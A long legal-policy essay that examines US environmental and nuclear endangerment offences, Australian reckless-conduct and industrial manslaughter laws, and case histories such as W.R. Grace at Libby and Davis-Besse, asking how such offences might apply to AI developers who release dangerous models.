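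The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) governs hazardous waste. Under its *Federal enforcement* section in the U.S. Code, a person commits knowing endangerment by handling such waste illegally, for example without a permit, while knowing that this places someone else "in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury". Storing or dumping the waste without a permit carries up to five years in prison, or up to fifteen if the person knows of the danger.

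The Clean Water Act has a similar offence for illegal discharges, which the US Environmental Protection Agency summarises in the same terms. Under the Clean Air Act, the prosecutor doesn't have to identify a separate rule that was broken. Knowingly releasing a listed pollutant into the outdoor air is enough, unless the release complied with an official emissions standard or permit.

| Statute | Offence added | What the defendant must knowingly do | Maximum for an individual | Maximum fine for an organisation |
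| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCRA | 1980 | Handle hazardous waste illegally | 15 years and $250,000 | $1 million |
| Clean Water Act | 1987 | Breach a discharge rule or permit | 15 years and $250,000 | $1 million |
| Clean Air Act | 1990 | Release a listed pollutant | 15 years and a fine | $1 million per violation |

The danger must come from the violation itself. ELR's *United States v. Borowski* (1992) records a ruling that the Clean Water Act offence did not cover employees endangered by handling chemicals at work. The crime was discharging the waste into the sewer, which was not what put them at risk. An AI law modelled on these statutes could fail in the same way if the violation were failing to file a report, since that does not usually endanger anyone, though releasing an untested model might.

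Under RCRA and the Clean Air Act, a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that the people in danger consented and that the danger was a foreseeable hazard of their job, or of medical treatment or an experiment whose risks they knew. An AI developer might use this defence if its own testers were at risk, but not if the public was.

Actual harm can still increase the sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* set a starting offence level for knowing endangerment that meant roughly four to five years in prison for a first offender, and it allowed judges to impose a longer sentence if someone died or was seriously injured.

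### Knowledge and imminent danger

When Congress created the RCRA offence in 1980, prosecutors also had to prove either an inexcusable disregard for human life or extreme indifference to it. Environmental Protection's *A stitch in time* (2000) reports that prosecutors obtained no indictments until Congress removed this requirement in 1984. The 1984 amendment also raised the maximum sentence to 15 years.

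Under RCRA, a person knows the result of their conduct if they are aware, or believe, that the conduct is "substantially certain to cause danger". They need not be certain that it will injure anyone. In the revolver example from *Hall*, the person pulling the trigger is certain to endanger the victim, but not certain to kill them.

The Clean Air Act does not repeat this definition, but both statutes limit how prosecutors can prove what an individual knew. Only the defendant's own awareness or belief counts, so a court cannot attribute a colleague's knowledge to an executive. Jurors may infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including steps the defendant took to avoid learning the truth. These limits do not protect companies, and some federal courts have let jurors add together what different employees knew.

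Neither statute defines "imminent danger". The term's meaning came up in *United States of America v. Protex Industries, Inc* (Saffels, 1989), in which a federal appeals court upheld the first RCRA endangerment conviction.

### The drum workers

In Colorado, Protex bought used 55-gallon drums, many of which had held toxic chemicals, and cleaned and repainted them. Its safety measures for the workers were badly inadequate. A jury convicted the company of 16 crimes, including knowingly endangering three employees. Government experts testified that two of them had a form of solvent poisoning that affects personality and self-control, and may have had a worse form that permanently damages memory. The experts could not show that the third was ill, but they said all three had a permanently higher risk of cancer.

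The trial judge told jurors that danger was imminent if conditions "could reasonably be expected to cause" death or serious injury unless fixed. Protex argued that the test should have been substantial certainty. The appeals court disagreed because that phrase describes what the defendant must know, not how likely the injury must be.

The third worker's case shows that prosecutors do not have to prove an injury. But his two colleagues had fallen ill after exposure to the same chemicals, which made the danger to him much easier to believe. The court relied on the solvent poisoning and did not decide whether a higher risk of cancer alone would have been enough.

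Protex also complained that inspectors took soil samples in 1984 and 1985 and broke the law by never sending it the results. The court held that this was no defence because the company had its own duty to comply. An AI developer could expect a similar ruling if a government institute tested its model and failed to pass on a bad result.

Prosecutors have also won convictions against individuals. Allen Elias, who ran a fertiliser business in Idaho, sent workers into a tank of cyanide waste without protective equipment, and one suffered permanent brain damage. Judge Nelson recounts that a jury convicted Elias of RCRA knowing endangerment after a three-and-a-half-week trial. As in *Protex*, the victims were a few identifiable workers and the injuries appeared fairly quickly.

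### Asbestos at Libby

The W.R. Grace case involved a whole town and diseases that can take decades to develop. From 1963 to 1990, the chemical company W.R. Grace mined vermiculite, a mineral used in attic insulation and garden soil, near Libby, Montana. The ore contained asbestos. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm acquitted in asbestos case*, mine waste went into the high school running track and the community ice rink, and an estimated 1,200 residents died or developed cancer or lung disease. *Jury acquits Grace Libby asbestos case* (Johnson, 2009) put the deaths at 200 or more, in a town of about 2,600.

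On 7 February 2005, a federal grand jury indicted Grace and seven current or former executives. Clement, Tenpas and colleagues, in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. United States*, the government's later brief to the Supreme Court, list ten counts:

- one of conspiracy, with two aims: endangering people by releasing asbestos, and obstructing the government's investigations and clean-up
- three of knowing endangerment under the Clean Air Act, against the company and some of the executives
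- two of wire fraud, which prosecutors later dropped
- four of obstruction of justice.

W.R. Grace faced fines of up to $280 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *W.R. Grace acquitted in Montana asbestos case*. The potential fines were far above the Clean Air Act's $1 million per violation because federal law also allows a fine of twice the profit from a crime.

### The pre-trial rulings

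Judge Donald Molloy set a firm trial date of September 2006. The defendants then filed about 70 substantive motions, and several of his rulings went badly for the prosecution.

In June 2006, the judge dismissed the endangerment part of the conspiracy charge. Prosecutors had to show that someone had acted to further the conspiracy within the five-year limitation period, and he thought the recent acts they listed were only obstruction. The defendants had filed their motion to dismiss three months late, but he considered it because the government had been "a step slow" in handing over evidence, as JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses criminal charge against WR Grace in asbestos case* (2006) reports. Prosecutors obtained a revised indictment within three weeks, and he dismissed the same part again.

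In August the judge ruled on what counted as asbestos. The Clean Air Act lists "asbestos" as a pollutant without qualification, whereas the EPA's civil regulations cover only six commercially useful minerals. About 84 per cent of the Libby asbestos was winchite and 11 per cent was richterite, neither of which was among the six. The EPA had acknowledged in a report, quoted in vLex's *U.S. v. Grace*, that none of its regulations explicitly covered either mineral. He adopted the narrower definition, which excluded evidence relating to 95 per cent of the contamination. The government replied that the fibres would count even under that definition, since Grace had called them tremolite, a regulated type, and had set up a "tremolite committee" to deal with them.

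The appeals court reversed most of these rulings in *United States v. W. R. Grace* (Fletcher, 2007). It restored the endangerment part of the conspiracy charge and held that "asbestos" had its ordinary meaning. Grace, an industrial chemical company that had known of the health risks since at least 1976, could hardly claim to misunderstand the term. The court also ruled out Grace's defence that it had complied with an emissions standard, because no such standard applied to asbestos from mines.

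Federal researchers screened Libby residents and found that lung abnormalities were more common in people exposed to asbestos in more ways. Molloy excluded the study, partly because it had no control group and could not prove causation. The appeals court allowed him to keep the study itself from the jury but said expert witnesses could still rely on it in forming their opinions.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the trial began in February 2009, nearly two and a half years late. Clement and colleagues had warned in their brief that witnesses were dying of asbestos diseases. One defendant, Alan Stringer, had also died.

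As the trial began, prosecutors asked the judge to let 34 Libby residents watch. He usually kept witnesses out of the courtroom until they testified, but federal law gives crime victims a right to attend. He refused because he saw no "identifiable" victims. Brennan suggests in *Are Libby Residents Crime Victims?* that the judge believed endangering people does not amount to harming them. The appeals court reversed this order too.

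### The trial and acquittals

The prosecution relied heavily on Robert Locke, a former Grace executive who testified that the company's leaders knew about the danger and hid it. Prosecutors had presented him as independent. During the trial, it emerged that he had worked closely with federal investigators, who had offered him immunity, and that prosecutors had not given the defence the e-mails showing how close the relationship was. The judge said Locke "came as close as I would ever want to see to perjury", threw out most of his testimony and told jurors to be sceptical of the rest.

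Legal Newsline's *The Libby verdict* quotes the written order in which the judge blamed incompetence and poor planning but found no deliberate misconduct. A critic quoted in another Legal Newsline article thought the judge had gone too far in discrediting the prosecution in front of the jury.

The defence argued that Grace had inherited a badly contaminated operation in 1963 and spent years cleaning it up. Prosecutors dropped the charges against two executives during the trial. On 8 May 2009, after 11 weeks of evidence and little more than a day of deliberation, the jury acquitted the company and the three executives still on trial: Jack Wolter, Henry Eschenbach and Robert Bettacchi. Grace's in-house lawyer, O. Mario Favorito, had won a separate trial because his defence depended on confidential conversations with the company. Prosecutors dropped his case a few weeks after the verdict.

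### Why the prosecution failed

The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can be sure which weakness mattered most. David Uhlmann, who led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section when it brought the charges, called the failure over Locke's e-mails a significant mistake. But he also said the case would have been hard to win even in the best of circumstances.

The dates were a serious problem even without that mistake. Congress created the Clean Air Act offence in the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (1990), approved on 15 November 1990, the year the mine closed. Prosecutors therefore could not use it to punish nearly three decades of dust from mining. For the conspiracy, they also needed an act after 3 November 1999. They had to rely on Grace's later handling of the contamination, such as selling contaminated property and allegedly misleading officials about it. This was an unusual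 use of the statute, and in one of his orders in *U.S. v. Grace*, Judge Molloy (2006) called the issue before him "yet another question of first impression".

The slow development of asbestos diseases made this worse. Under the *Protex* definition, a danger can be imminent even if the illness will take years to appear. But asbestos exposure accumulates, and the people dying in Libby had mostly breathed the dust long before the offence existed. Wolter said after the verdict that residents had suffered immensely from exposures going back 50 or 60 years, but "that's not what the trial was about". The screening study also looked at exposure before the end of 1990. To convict, jurors had to find that the much smaller releases of later years had put someone in imminent danger.

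The jurors also had to decide what each executive knew about those later releases. Plenty of evidence showed that Grace knew asbestos was dangerous, but it was harder to prove that a particular executive knew that a particular release, years after the mine closed, was endangering someone. Locke was supposed to help prove this, so losing him badly damaged the prosecution's case. The allegation of a cover-up also had a weakness. Kirk Hartley, a lawyer who defends asbestos companies, pointed out that scientists had published papers about disease in Libby in the 1970s.

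Grace also had a larger legal team than the government, reportedly at least 50 lawyers and support staff against fewer than a dozen. Uhlmann doubted that this explained the verdict, because the government is usually outnumbered in corporate cases and generally does well in them.

### A developer whose tests showed danger

None of the three statutes covers an AI model, which is neither hazardous waste nor a pollutant. But a legislature could copy their structure and make it a crime to release a frontier model in breach of a safety rule while knowing that this puts people in imminent danger. Suppose the chief executive runs the biological weapons test this time, and it shows that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. She reads the report and still releases the model, which the law forbids.

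The time limits that hurt the Grace prosecution should not matter much here, because the release has a known date and prosecutors could bring charges the next day. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also continues to provide it every day. The exception is a model whose weights the developer published for anyone to download before the law took effect. Copies would keep circulating, as the mine waste remained in Libby's running track, and prosecutors would again have to look for a later crime.

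Knowledge would also be easier to prove, because a dated report that the chief executive had read is better evidence than a former colleague's memory. The report would be much less useful against an executive who had seen only a reassuring summary. In that case, prosecutors might convict the company but no individual.

The executive who skips the test and writes "10 per cent" in her diary is a harder case, because the figure could mean two things. She may be sure that the model can help make a pathogen and think there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will use it that way. If so, she knows she is creating a danger, like the person with the revolver. Or she may think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the model can help make one. In that case, she believes the model is probably harmless, and she is not substantially certain of endangering anyone.

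A test would settle the second kind of doubt, so this offence would give developers a reason not to run one. Jurors can consider a defendant's efforts to avoid the truth, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because they must still find that she actually knew or believed the danger existed. A legislature that copied the offence would therefore need a separate penalty for skipping the test.

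The "imminent danger" requirement would cause trouble again, for different reasons. The asbestos at Libby was certainly harmful but slow to act. An AI-assisted attack could kill quickly, but only if someone decided to carry one out, and making the pathogen might take months. Jurors might accept that an attack could reasonably be expected if millions of people had access to the model and its safeguards were weak. They would be unlikely to accept this if the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000, even with a million lives at stake. An offence of recklessly risking a catastrophe is better suited to unlikely disasters because it can take their size into account.

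Prosecutors can avoid withholding e-mails, but an AI case, like Grace's, would involve huge numbers of documents and probably former employees who had been talking to investigators. Disputes over definitions would be harder to avoid. If a criminal statute banned releasing a model with "dangerous biological capabilities" and a regulator's testing rules defined the phrase more narrowly, the developer's lawyers would make the same argument Grace's lawyers made about asbestos. A legislature could prevent this by stating in the criminal statute which definition applies.

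Legislators would also have to decide whether to copy the Clean Air Act's protection for pollutant releases that meet an official standard. A similar rule for AI would give developers certainty, but it would protect a developer whose model had passed every required test even if the developer knew from its private tests that the model was dangerous.

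## Reckless conduct and industrial manslaughter in Australian work safety law

A knowing endangerment offence would not cover a developer who only suspects that a model is dangerous. Australian work safety law requires less than knowledge. An employer who recklessly exposes someone to a risk of death commits a serious crime, even if nobody gets hurt. Between 2004 and 2024, every Australian jurisdiction also created a crime of *industrial manslaughter* for cases where someone dies. The two offences apply to the same businesses and often to the same accidents, so Australia provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between conduct-based and outcome-based offences.

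### Three categories of breach

Every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria has enacted a version of the model Work Health and Safety (WHS) Act. The model Act requires anyone who runs a business to do what is reasonably practicable to keep workers safe and to avoid putting other people at risk through its work. The current text, the *Model WHS Bill* (2025) from the national policy agency Safe Work Australia, contains three offences of breaching a health and safety duty.

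A roofing firm that lets its staff use a worn stepladder from which nobody could fall far has failed in its duty. This is a Category 3 offence, with a maximum fine of $700,000 for a company (all amounts are in Australian dollars). If the firm sends a worker onto a high roof with no guard rail, its failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. This is a Category 2 offence, with a maximum fine of about $2.1 million. Section 31 creates the Category 1 offence, which applies when a duty holder exposes someone to that risk recklessly or with gross negligence, and without a reasonable excuse. The maximum fine for a company is then about $10.4 million, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years.

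None of the three offence categories requires an injury, but Categories 1 and 2 are concrete endangerment offences because the prosecutor has to prove that someone was exposed to the danger. Only Category 1 has a mental element.

That element was originally recklessness alone. A national review in 2008 recommended adding gross negligence, but ministers refused because they thought it would interfere with local manslaughter laws. New South Wales added it in 2020, and the model Act followed in 2022, according to HSF Kramer's *Australia changes to the model work health and safety laws* (2022). As a result, section 31, unlike the American endangerment offences, can apply to an executive who never noticed the risk.

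In Western Australia, by contrast, the Category 1 offence applies only if the conduct caused death or serious injury, according to Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026), so even the reckless-conduct offence is outcome-based.

### The duty on company officers

Company officers, such as directors, have a separate duty under section 27 to exercise due diligence. They must take reasonable steps to keep their safety knowledge up to date, understand the hazards of the business, and make sure it has the resources to control them. They must also make sure that the company responds in time to information about risks, and verify that all this is happening. An officer who recklessly neglects these steps and so exposes someone to a risk of death commits the Category 1 offence personally. A court can convict the officer even if the company has not been convicted.

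The duty to verify would help prosecute an AI executive who had seen only a reassuring summary of a worrying test. Section 27 would let prosecutors focus on what the executive did to find out, instead of having to show what the executive knew, as they did for each defendant in the W.R. Grace trial.

It is doubtful that the Act would cover the release of an AI model. The Act protects members of the public as well as workers, but only from risks that come from the business's work. A developer would argue that the danger came from what strangers later did with its product. Comcare, the federal work safety regulator, had already asked in 2018 for a clearer boundary between work safety law and the wider protection of the public.

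### Industrial manslaughter

Industrial manslaughter is roughly the Category 1 offence with the added requirement that someone died. In the version the law firm Maddocks describes, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant breached a health and safety duty, that the breach caused someone's death, and that the defendant was reckless or grossly negligent. The conduct need only have contributed substantially to the death, and there is no time limit on bringing the charge.

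The mental element of industrial manslaughter varies between states. *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws* (Neilson, 2026) includes a table by researchers Trajce Cvetkovski and Neville Weston that lists negligence for Queensland and Victoria, gross negligence for New South Wales, and knowing disregard of a likely outcome for Western Australia.

The Australian Capital Territory created the first industrial manslaughter offence in Australia, in its general criminal statute. Queensland was the first to put one in a work safety Act, in October 2017. A year earlier, a concrete wall had crushed two construction workers at a Brisbane racecourse, and four visitors had died on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park. The table lists the jurisdictions in order of adoption, with company fines as of August 2026.

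| Jurisdiction | Manslaughter offence began | Maximum prison term for manslaughter | Maximum company fine for manslaughter | Maximum company fine for reckless conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Capital Territory | 2004 | 20 years | $18 million | $12.3 million |
| Queensland | 2017 | 20 years | $10 million | $3 million |
| Northern Territory | February 2020 | Life | $12.6 million | $3 million |
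| Victoria | July 2020 | 25 years | $20.9 million | $4.2 million |
| Western Australia | 2022 | 20 years | $10 million | $3.5 million |
| South Australia | July 2024 | 20 years | $18 million | $3 million |
| Commonwealth (federal) | July 2024 | 25 years | $18 million | $17 million |
| New South Wales | September 2024 | 25 years | $20 million | $11.6 million |
| Tasmania | October 2024 | 21 years | $18 million | $3 million |

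In South Australia and Tasmania, a death multiplies the maximum fine by six. Under the federal Act it makes almost no difference.

### Why governments added a crime of causing death

The model Act's designers had deliberately left manslaughter out. The 2008 review warned that "the natural abhorrence felt towards work-related deaths" would distort the law. It argued that penalties should depend on how culpable the employer was, because serious failures that happened to kill nobody might otherwise go unpunished, and that this approach would deter better.

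Ten years later, Marie Boland's *Review of the model WHS laws* for Safe Work Australia recommended adding the offence. Many people had told her that a grossly negligent employer who killed someone should be prosecuted for the death itself. General manslaughter law seldom worked against large companies, for the same reason as in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case. In some states manslaughter was punishable only by prison, so a company could not be sentenced for it. States were also starting to write their own offences, and Boland wanted them to match. Queensland's offence covered only the deaths of workers, so it would not have applied to the four visitors killed at Dreamworld.

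Boland also wanted to keep the conduct-based Category 1 offence and add gross negligence to it. She expected heavier penalties to improve deterrence, but had little evidence that they would. Safe Work Australia's *Decision RIS 2018 Review of model WHS laws* (2021) found that no supporter of an outcome-based offence had shown why it would save more lives or produce more convictions. The agency backed only the change to Category 1. Governments went ahead with the manslaughter offence anyway, and the model Act now leaves a space for it, with a recommended maximum of 20 years in prison or an $18 million fine for a company.

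### The convictions

Australia's first conviction for industrial manslaughter came in Queensland in 2020. In May 2019 a forklift reversed into Barry Willis, a worker at a Brisbane car-wrecking yard, and crushed him against a truck. He died in hospital. The driver had no forklift licence, and the company, Brisbane Auto Recycling, had no written safety procedures. The company pleaded guilty to industrial manslaughter and was fined $3 million. Prosecutors charged its two directors over the same death with the Category 1 offence, which is conduct-based. Both pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences of ten months.

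In 2022, Jeffrey Owen became the first person convicted of industrial manslaughter. Owen ran a small Queensland business that repaired electric motors, and his negligence led to a man being crushed under a generator. The court sentenced him to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. Safe Work Australia's *Consultation RIS 2018 Review recommendations* records that a Victorian court had already jailed a business owner for reckless conduct under that state's own Act, also after a worker's death.

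Australia had recorded six convictions for industrial manslaughter by May 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). The outlet campaigns against these laws as a distraction, but lawyers who want them to work also report very few convictions. The mining contractor Mastermyne received one of the largest penalties, a $7 million fine, after an underground roof collapse killed a miner. Prosecutors did not charge any of its officers with manslaughter. Neilson reports that no executive responsible for a company's culture has been convicted.

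Safe Work Australia knew of four Category 1 prosecutions nationally up to the end of 2019, about eight years after the first jurisdictions adopted the model Act. By comparison, there were 133 completed work safety cases of all kinds in 2016–17 alone. Category 1 cases were still rare in July 2026, when Neilson described Category 2 charges as a "dime a dozen".

### Cases where nobody was hurt

Two of the four early prosecutions involved deaths. In one, Cudal Lime Products pleaded guilty and paid a $900,000 fine. In the other, a jury convicted Gary Lavin, an officer of a roofing company, after a worker fell from a roof with no safety rail along its edge. An appeal court set the conviction aside, and a second jury acquitted him.

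The remaining two prosecutions came from one incident in South Australia, in which two men squirted flammable liquid onto an apprentice's clothes and shoes and set it alight. They would have been guilty whether or not the apprentice was burned, and were fined $21,000 and $12,000.

Three more Category 1 cases were under way in 2019. One concerned a worker who was badly scalded at a meatworks, and the others followed a fatal crane accident and a fatal explosion. Of the six incidents behind all these prosecutions, only the attack on the apprentice could have ended without a serious injury. That attack, in which the apprentice was set on fire by a colleague, was not much like the corporate risk-taking that section 31 is meant to deter.

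Boland also observed that most work safety prosecutions follow an injury or a death, and she expected that prosecutors would rarely bring a Category 1 case unless someone had died. Although the offence is conduct-based, prosecutors have mostly used it as if it were outcome-based.

Part of the explanation is that regulators don't hear about many dangers. Employers must immediately report certain dangerous incidents, such as a gas leak or a collapsing structure that puts someone at serious and immediate risk, even if no one is hurt. But under the model Act, the maximum fine for a company that fails to report is $70,000, about 1/150th of the maximum for a Category 1 offence. A company that has had a serious near miss with no outside witnesses may prefer to risk the smaller fine. If nothing has gone wrong yet, there is no incident to report, and an inspector has to find the hazard.

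For an inspector who finds a serious danger before anyone is hurt, a prohibition notice is usually a better response than prosecution because it stops the dangerous work at once. Boland's review reprinted guidance from New Zealand's regulator that tells inspectors to respond to serious and immediate danger with such a notice, or to get the problem fixed before they leave. This protects workers much faster than a trial would, but it also makes a trial look less necessary, especially to a regulator with a limited budget and a recent death to investigate. The model Act lets people ask the regulator to prosecute if it has not done so within a set period, but hardly anyone is likely to ask when no one was hurt.

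Recklessness is also hard to prove. If a firm sends someone onto an unguarded roof, the prosecutor can charge Category 2 without proving what anyone was thinking. Boland thought the difficulty of proving recklessness might partly explain the shortage of Category 1 cases, so she wanted gross negligence added. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the Australian Capital Territory's manslaughter offence could be proved by negligence from the start and still produced no convictions in its first 15 years.

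### Deterrence when prosecutors wait for harm

The argument for punishing conduct depends on the state doing so before a disaster. If prosecutors in the earlier example acted only after a disaster, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected penalty for skipping the test would fall from 110 days in prison to less than three hours. The conduct-based offence would then deter less than the outcome-based offence, whose much longer sentence gave an expected penalty of a day and a half.

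The Australian record does not prove that conduct-based offences fail to deter. Work deaths fell from 3 per 100,000 workers in 2007 to 2 in 2012, when the model laws were starting to take effect, and to 1.5 in 2017. The decline began before the model Act, so the Act cannot explain all of it, and nobody has separated its effect from other causes. Employers may also respond to inspections and the much more common Category 2 charges.

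It is also unclear whether industrial manslaughter offences have made work safer. The World Socialist Web Site says they have brought no improvement, citing 190 worker deaths in 2017 and 180 in 2025. But the workforce grew over that period, and four of the nine offences took effect only in 2024.

An AI regulator might find it easier than Australian work safety inspectors do to prosecute before harm occurs. The inspectors are responsible for huge numbers of workplaces and nearly always have a recent death to deal with. A regulator with a handful of frontier developers could check whether each major release had passed its required test. But it would also be tempted to order the developer to run the test instead of prosecuting, particularly if the model then turned out to be safe.

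Legislators could make this less likely by setting the penalty for hiding a near miss close to the penalty for causing one, and by including a version of Category 2, so that a regulator that could not prove recklessness could still bring a charge. An Australian Senate inquiry in 2018 called for regulators to publish their reasons whenever they decided not to prosecute over a workplace death. An AI law could require the same for untested releases that hurt nobody.

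## Crimes of breaching a licence or safety rule

To convict an employer under Australia's reckless-conduct offence, a prosecutor must prove that the employer exposed someone to danger. American law on nuclear power, medicines and pollution also has simpler offences, for which prosecutors often need to prove only that the defendant broke a rule. They have used such offences when nobody was hurt. They have also used the general law against lying to the government, most notably after a near miss at a nuclear reactor.

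### Nuclear safety offences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bans running a reactor without a licence. Under *42 USC 2272*, anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets a general maximum of two years for wilfully breaking the Act's other provisions or certain regulations made under it. Neither offence requires proof of danger.

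Congress added a more specific offence, section 2273(b), in June 1980, fifteen months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. It applies to directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their parts. They commit the offence if they knowingly and wilfully break a rule and the breach significantly impairs a "basic component", or "could have resulted" in such an impairment if the breach had gone undetected. Basic components are the parts needed to hold in the coolant, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit a large release of radioactive material.

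Suppose a manager at a valve factory fakes a weld certificate, and an inspector spots the forgery before anyone installs the valve. The manager is still guilty if the bad weld could have significantly impaired a reactor's cooling system. To prove that the breach mattered to safety, the prosecutor only has to show what it could have done to one part of the plant, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a meltdown.

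An AI law could likewise list the most important safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens and controls that let staff shut a model down. It could then punish breaches that could have disabled one of these safeguards, without requiring prosecutors to prove how likely a pandemic was.

However, section 2273(b) does not cover the companies that operate reactors, which is a large gap. Its maximum prison sentence is only two years, the same as for the general offence, although the fine can reach $25,000 for each day of the breach. A similar offence for the Energy Department's contractors, added in 1988, is harder to prove because it requires that the breach, had it gone undetected, "would have resulted" in a nuclear incident, not just that it could have.

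### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, then run by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. A 2010 appeals court opinion gives the fullest account of what happened there, and is attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice of Material* (2010).

The reactor sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. Control rods enter through 69 nozzles in the vessel's lid, which is 6.5 inches thick. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and leave boric acid on the lid. If the crack is bad enough, the pressure can blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape.

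Workers could inspect the lid only when the plant shut down to refuel, every two years, and only by pushing a camera through small holes around the edge. In 1996 an engineer, Prasoon Goyal, estimated that he had inspected 50 or 60 per cent of it. He suggested adding access doors, but the company did not add them. By 2000 the deposits were so thick that technicians had to knock lumps off with bars. Another engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, put a formal hold on the lid, which required action before the reactor restarted. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, removed the hold, stating that workers would clean off all the deposits first, but they left some on the lid.

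In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at a similar plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told operators of high-risk reactors to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or justify waiting. Davis-Besse was due to refuel in April 2002, and stopping early would be expensive. In letters and meetings that autumn, the company argued that its past inspections had been good enough. The table compares its claims with the findings of the prosecution's expert, who later studied the inspection videos.

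| Inspection | Nozzles viewed, according to the company | Nozzles visible, according to the expert | Nozzles visible well enough for the required examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure was especially important because the company reasoned that if the nozzles had been sound in May 1996, no crack could be older than that. It calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe, so the reactor should be safe until late 2003. The NRC remained doubtful, but agreed to a compromise under which the plant would shut down on 16 February 2002.

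In March 2002 workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid, by chance, when one of the cracked nozzles moved. Acid had eaten all the way through the ordinary steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the water. There had been no accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes the hole as the near-failure of one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment.

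### The Davis-Besse prosecutions

In January 2006 FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company agreed to pay $28 million in return for a deferred prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The total included $4.3 million for community projects, such as restoring a wetland. The company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

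The Department said the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection. A penalty set that way is too small to deter a company with a fair chance of escaping detection. The NRC had also imposed a civil fine of $5.45 million. Both penalties were far smaller than the $600 million the company spent on repairing the damage and replacing the plant's power during its two-year closure (Claims Journal, 2008).

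A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and a contractor, Rodney Cook. Prosecutors charged them under the general law against lying to federal agencies rather than the Atomic Energy Act. The general law carries up to five years in prison for each offence, compared with two for wilfully breaking a nuclear safety regulation.

In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted Cook. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Another jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008. He received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009). Goyal and three other employees signed deferred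 prosecution agreements. Prosecutors charged no senior executives.

To win these convictions, the Davis-Besse prosecutors had to prove that the defendants had knowingly misled the NRC about the inspections, but not that anyone foresaw the hole. In the Fukushima prosecutions, by contrast, foreseeability was a major obstacle, and the defendants were acquitted.

Even so, the trial judge called the case against Geisen close. Geisen accepted that the statements were false, but said he had relied on others and had not known they were false at the time. The judge told jurors that they could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if Geisen had been aware of a high probability that the statements were false, but that carelessness was not enough. The appeals court upheld his convictions. Among other things, he had written reassuring captions for photographs of the lid without asking the people who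 had inspected it.

A majority of the NRC's own licensing board, however, found that the regulator's staff had not proved Geisen lied knowingly, even on the lower civil standard of proof, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2011). The Commission upheld the board's decision, which cancelled the NRC's order banning him from the industry. In a Supreme Court brief published by the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, Geisen's side objected that thousands of mid-level managers deal with government officials every day and could face similar charges. The Court declined to hear the case.

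It also seems unfair that the punishment fell on engineers. Siemaszko had tried to get the lid cleaned in 2000 and later asked for larger holes to inspect it through. After his conviction, the defence lawyer Billie Pirner Garde told Claims Journal that nuclear workers would be less likely to raise safety concerns. Her worry is plausible because Siemaszko's and Goyal's written warnings became evidence of what Geisen knew, and managers elsewhere might prefer not to receive such warnings.

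The case also does not show that a regulator can catch this kind of lie before something breaks. The criminal investigation started because of the hole. If the lid had corroded more slowly, the company might have cleaned or replaced it, and perhaps nobody would have checked the letters against the videos.

### Food, drugs and responsible officers

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 bans the sale of contaminated or mislabelled food and drugs, and of new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. A first offence requires no mental element and carries up to a year in prison, whereas the American Law Institute would allow only a fine for an offence with no mental element. The maximum rises to three years for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. Since 2012, someone who knowingly adulterates a drug in a way that is reasonably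 likely to cause death or serious harm can receive 20 years.

The basic offence can also apply to executives who did not know anything was wrong. Joseph Dotterweich was president of a company that bought drugs, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Some were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Frankfurter (1943), in *United States v. Dotterweich*, wrote that Congress had placed the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" because they, unlike the public, could at least find out about the danger.

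Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments, let alone took part in them. Murphy thought courts should not convict someone merely for holding a senior job unless Congress has clearly told them to.

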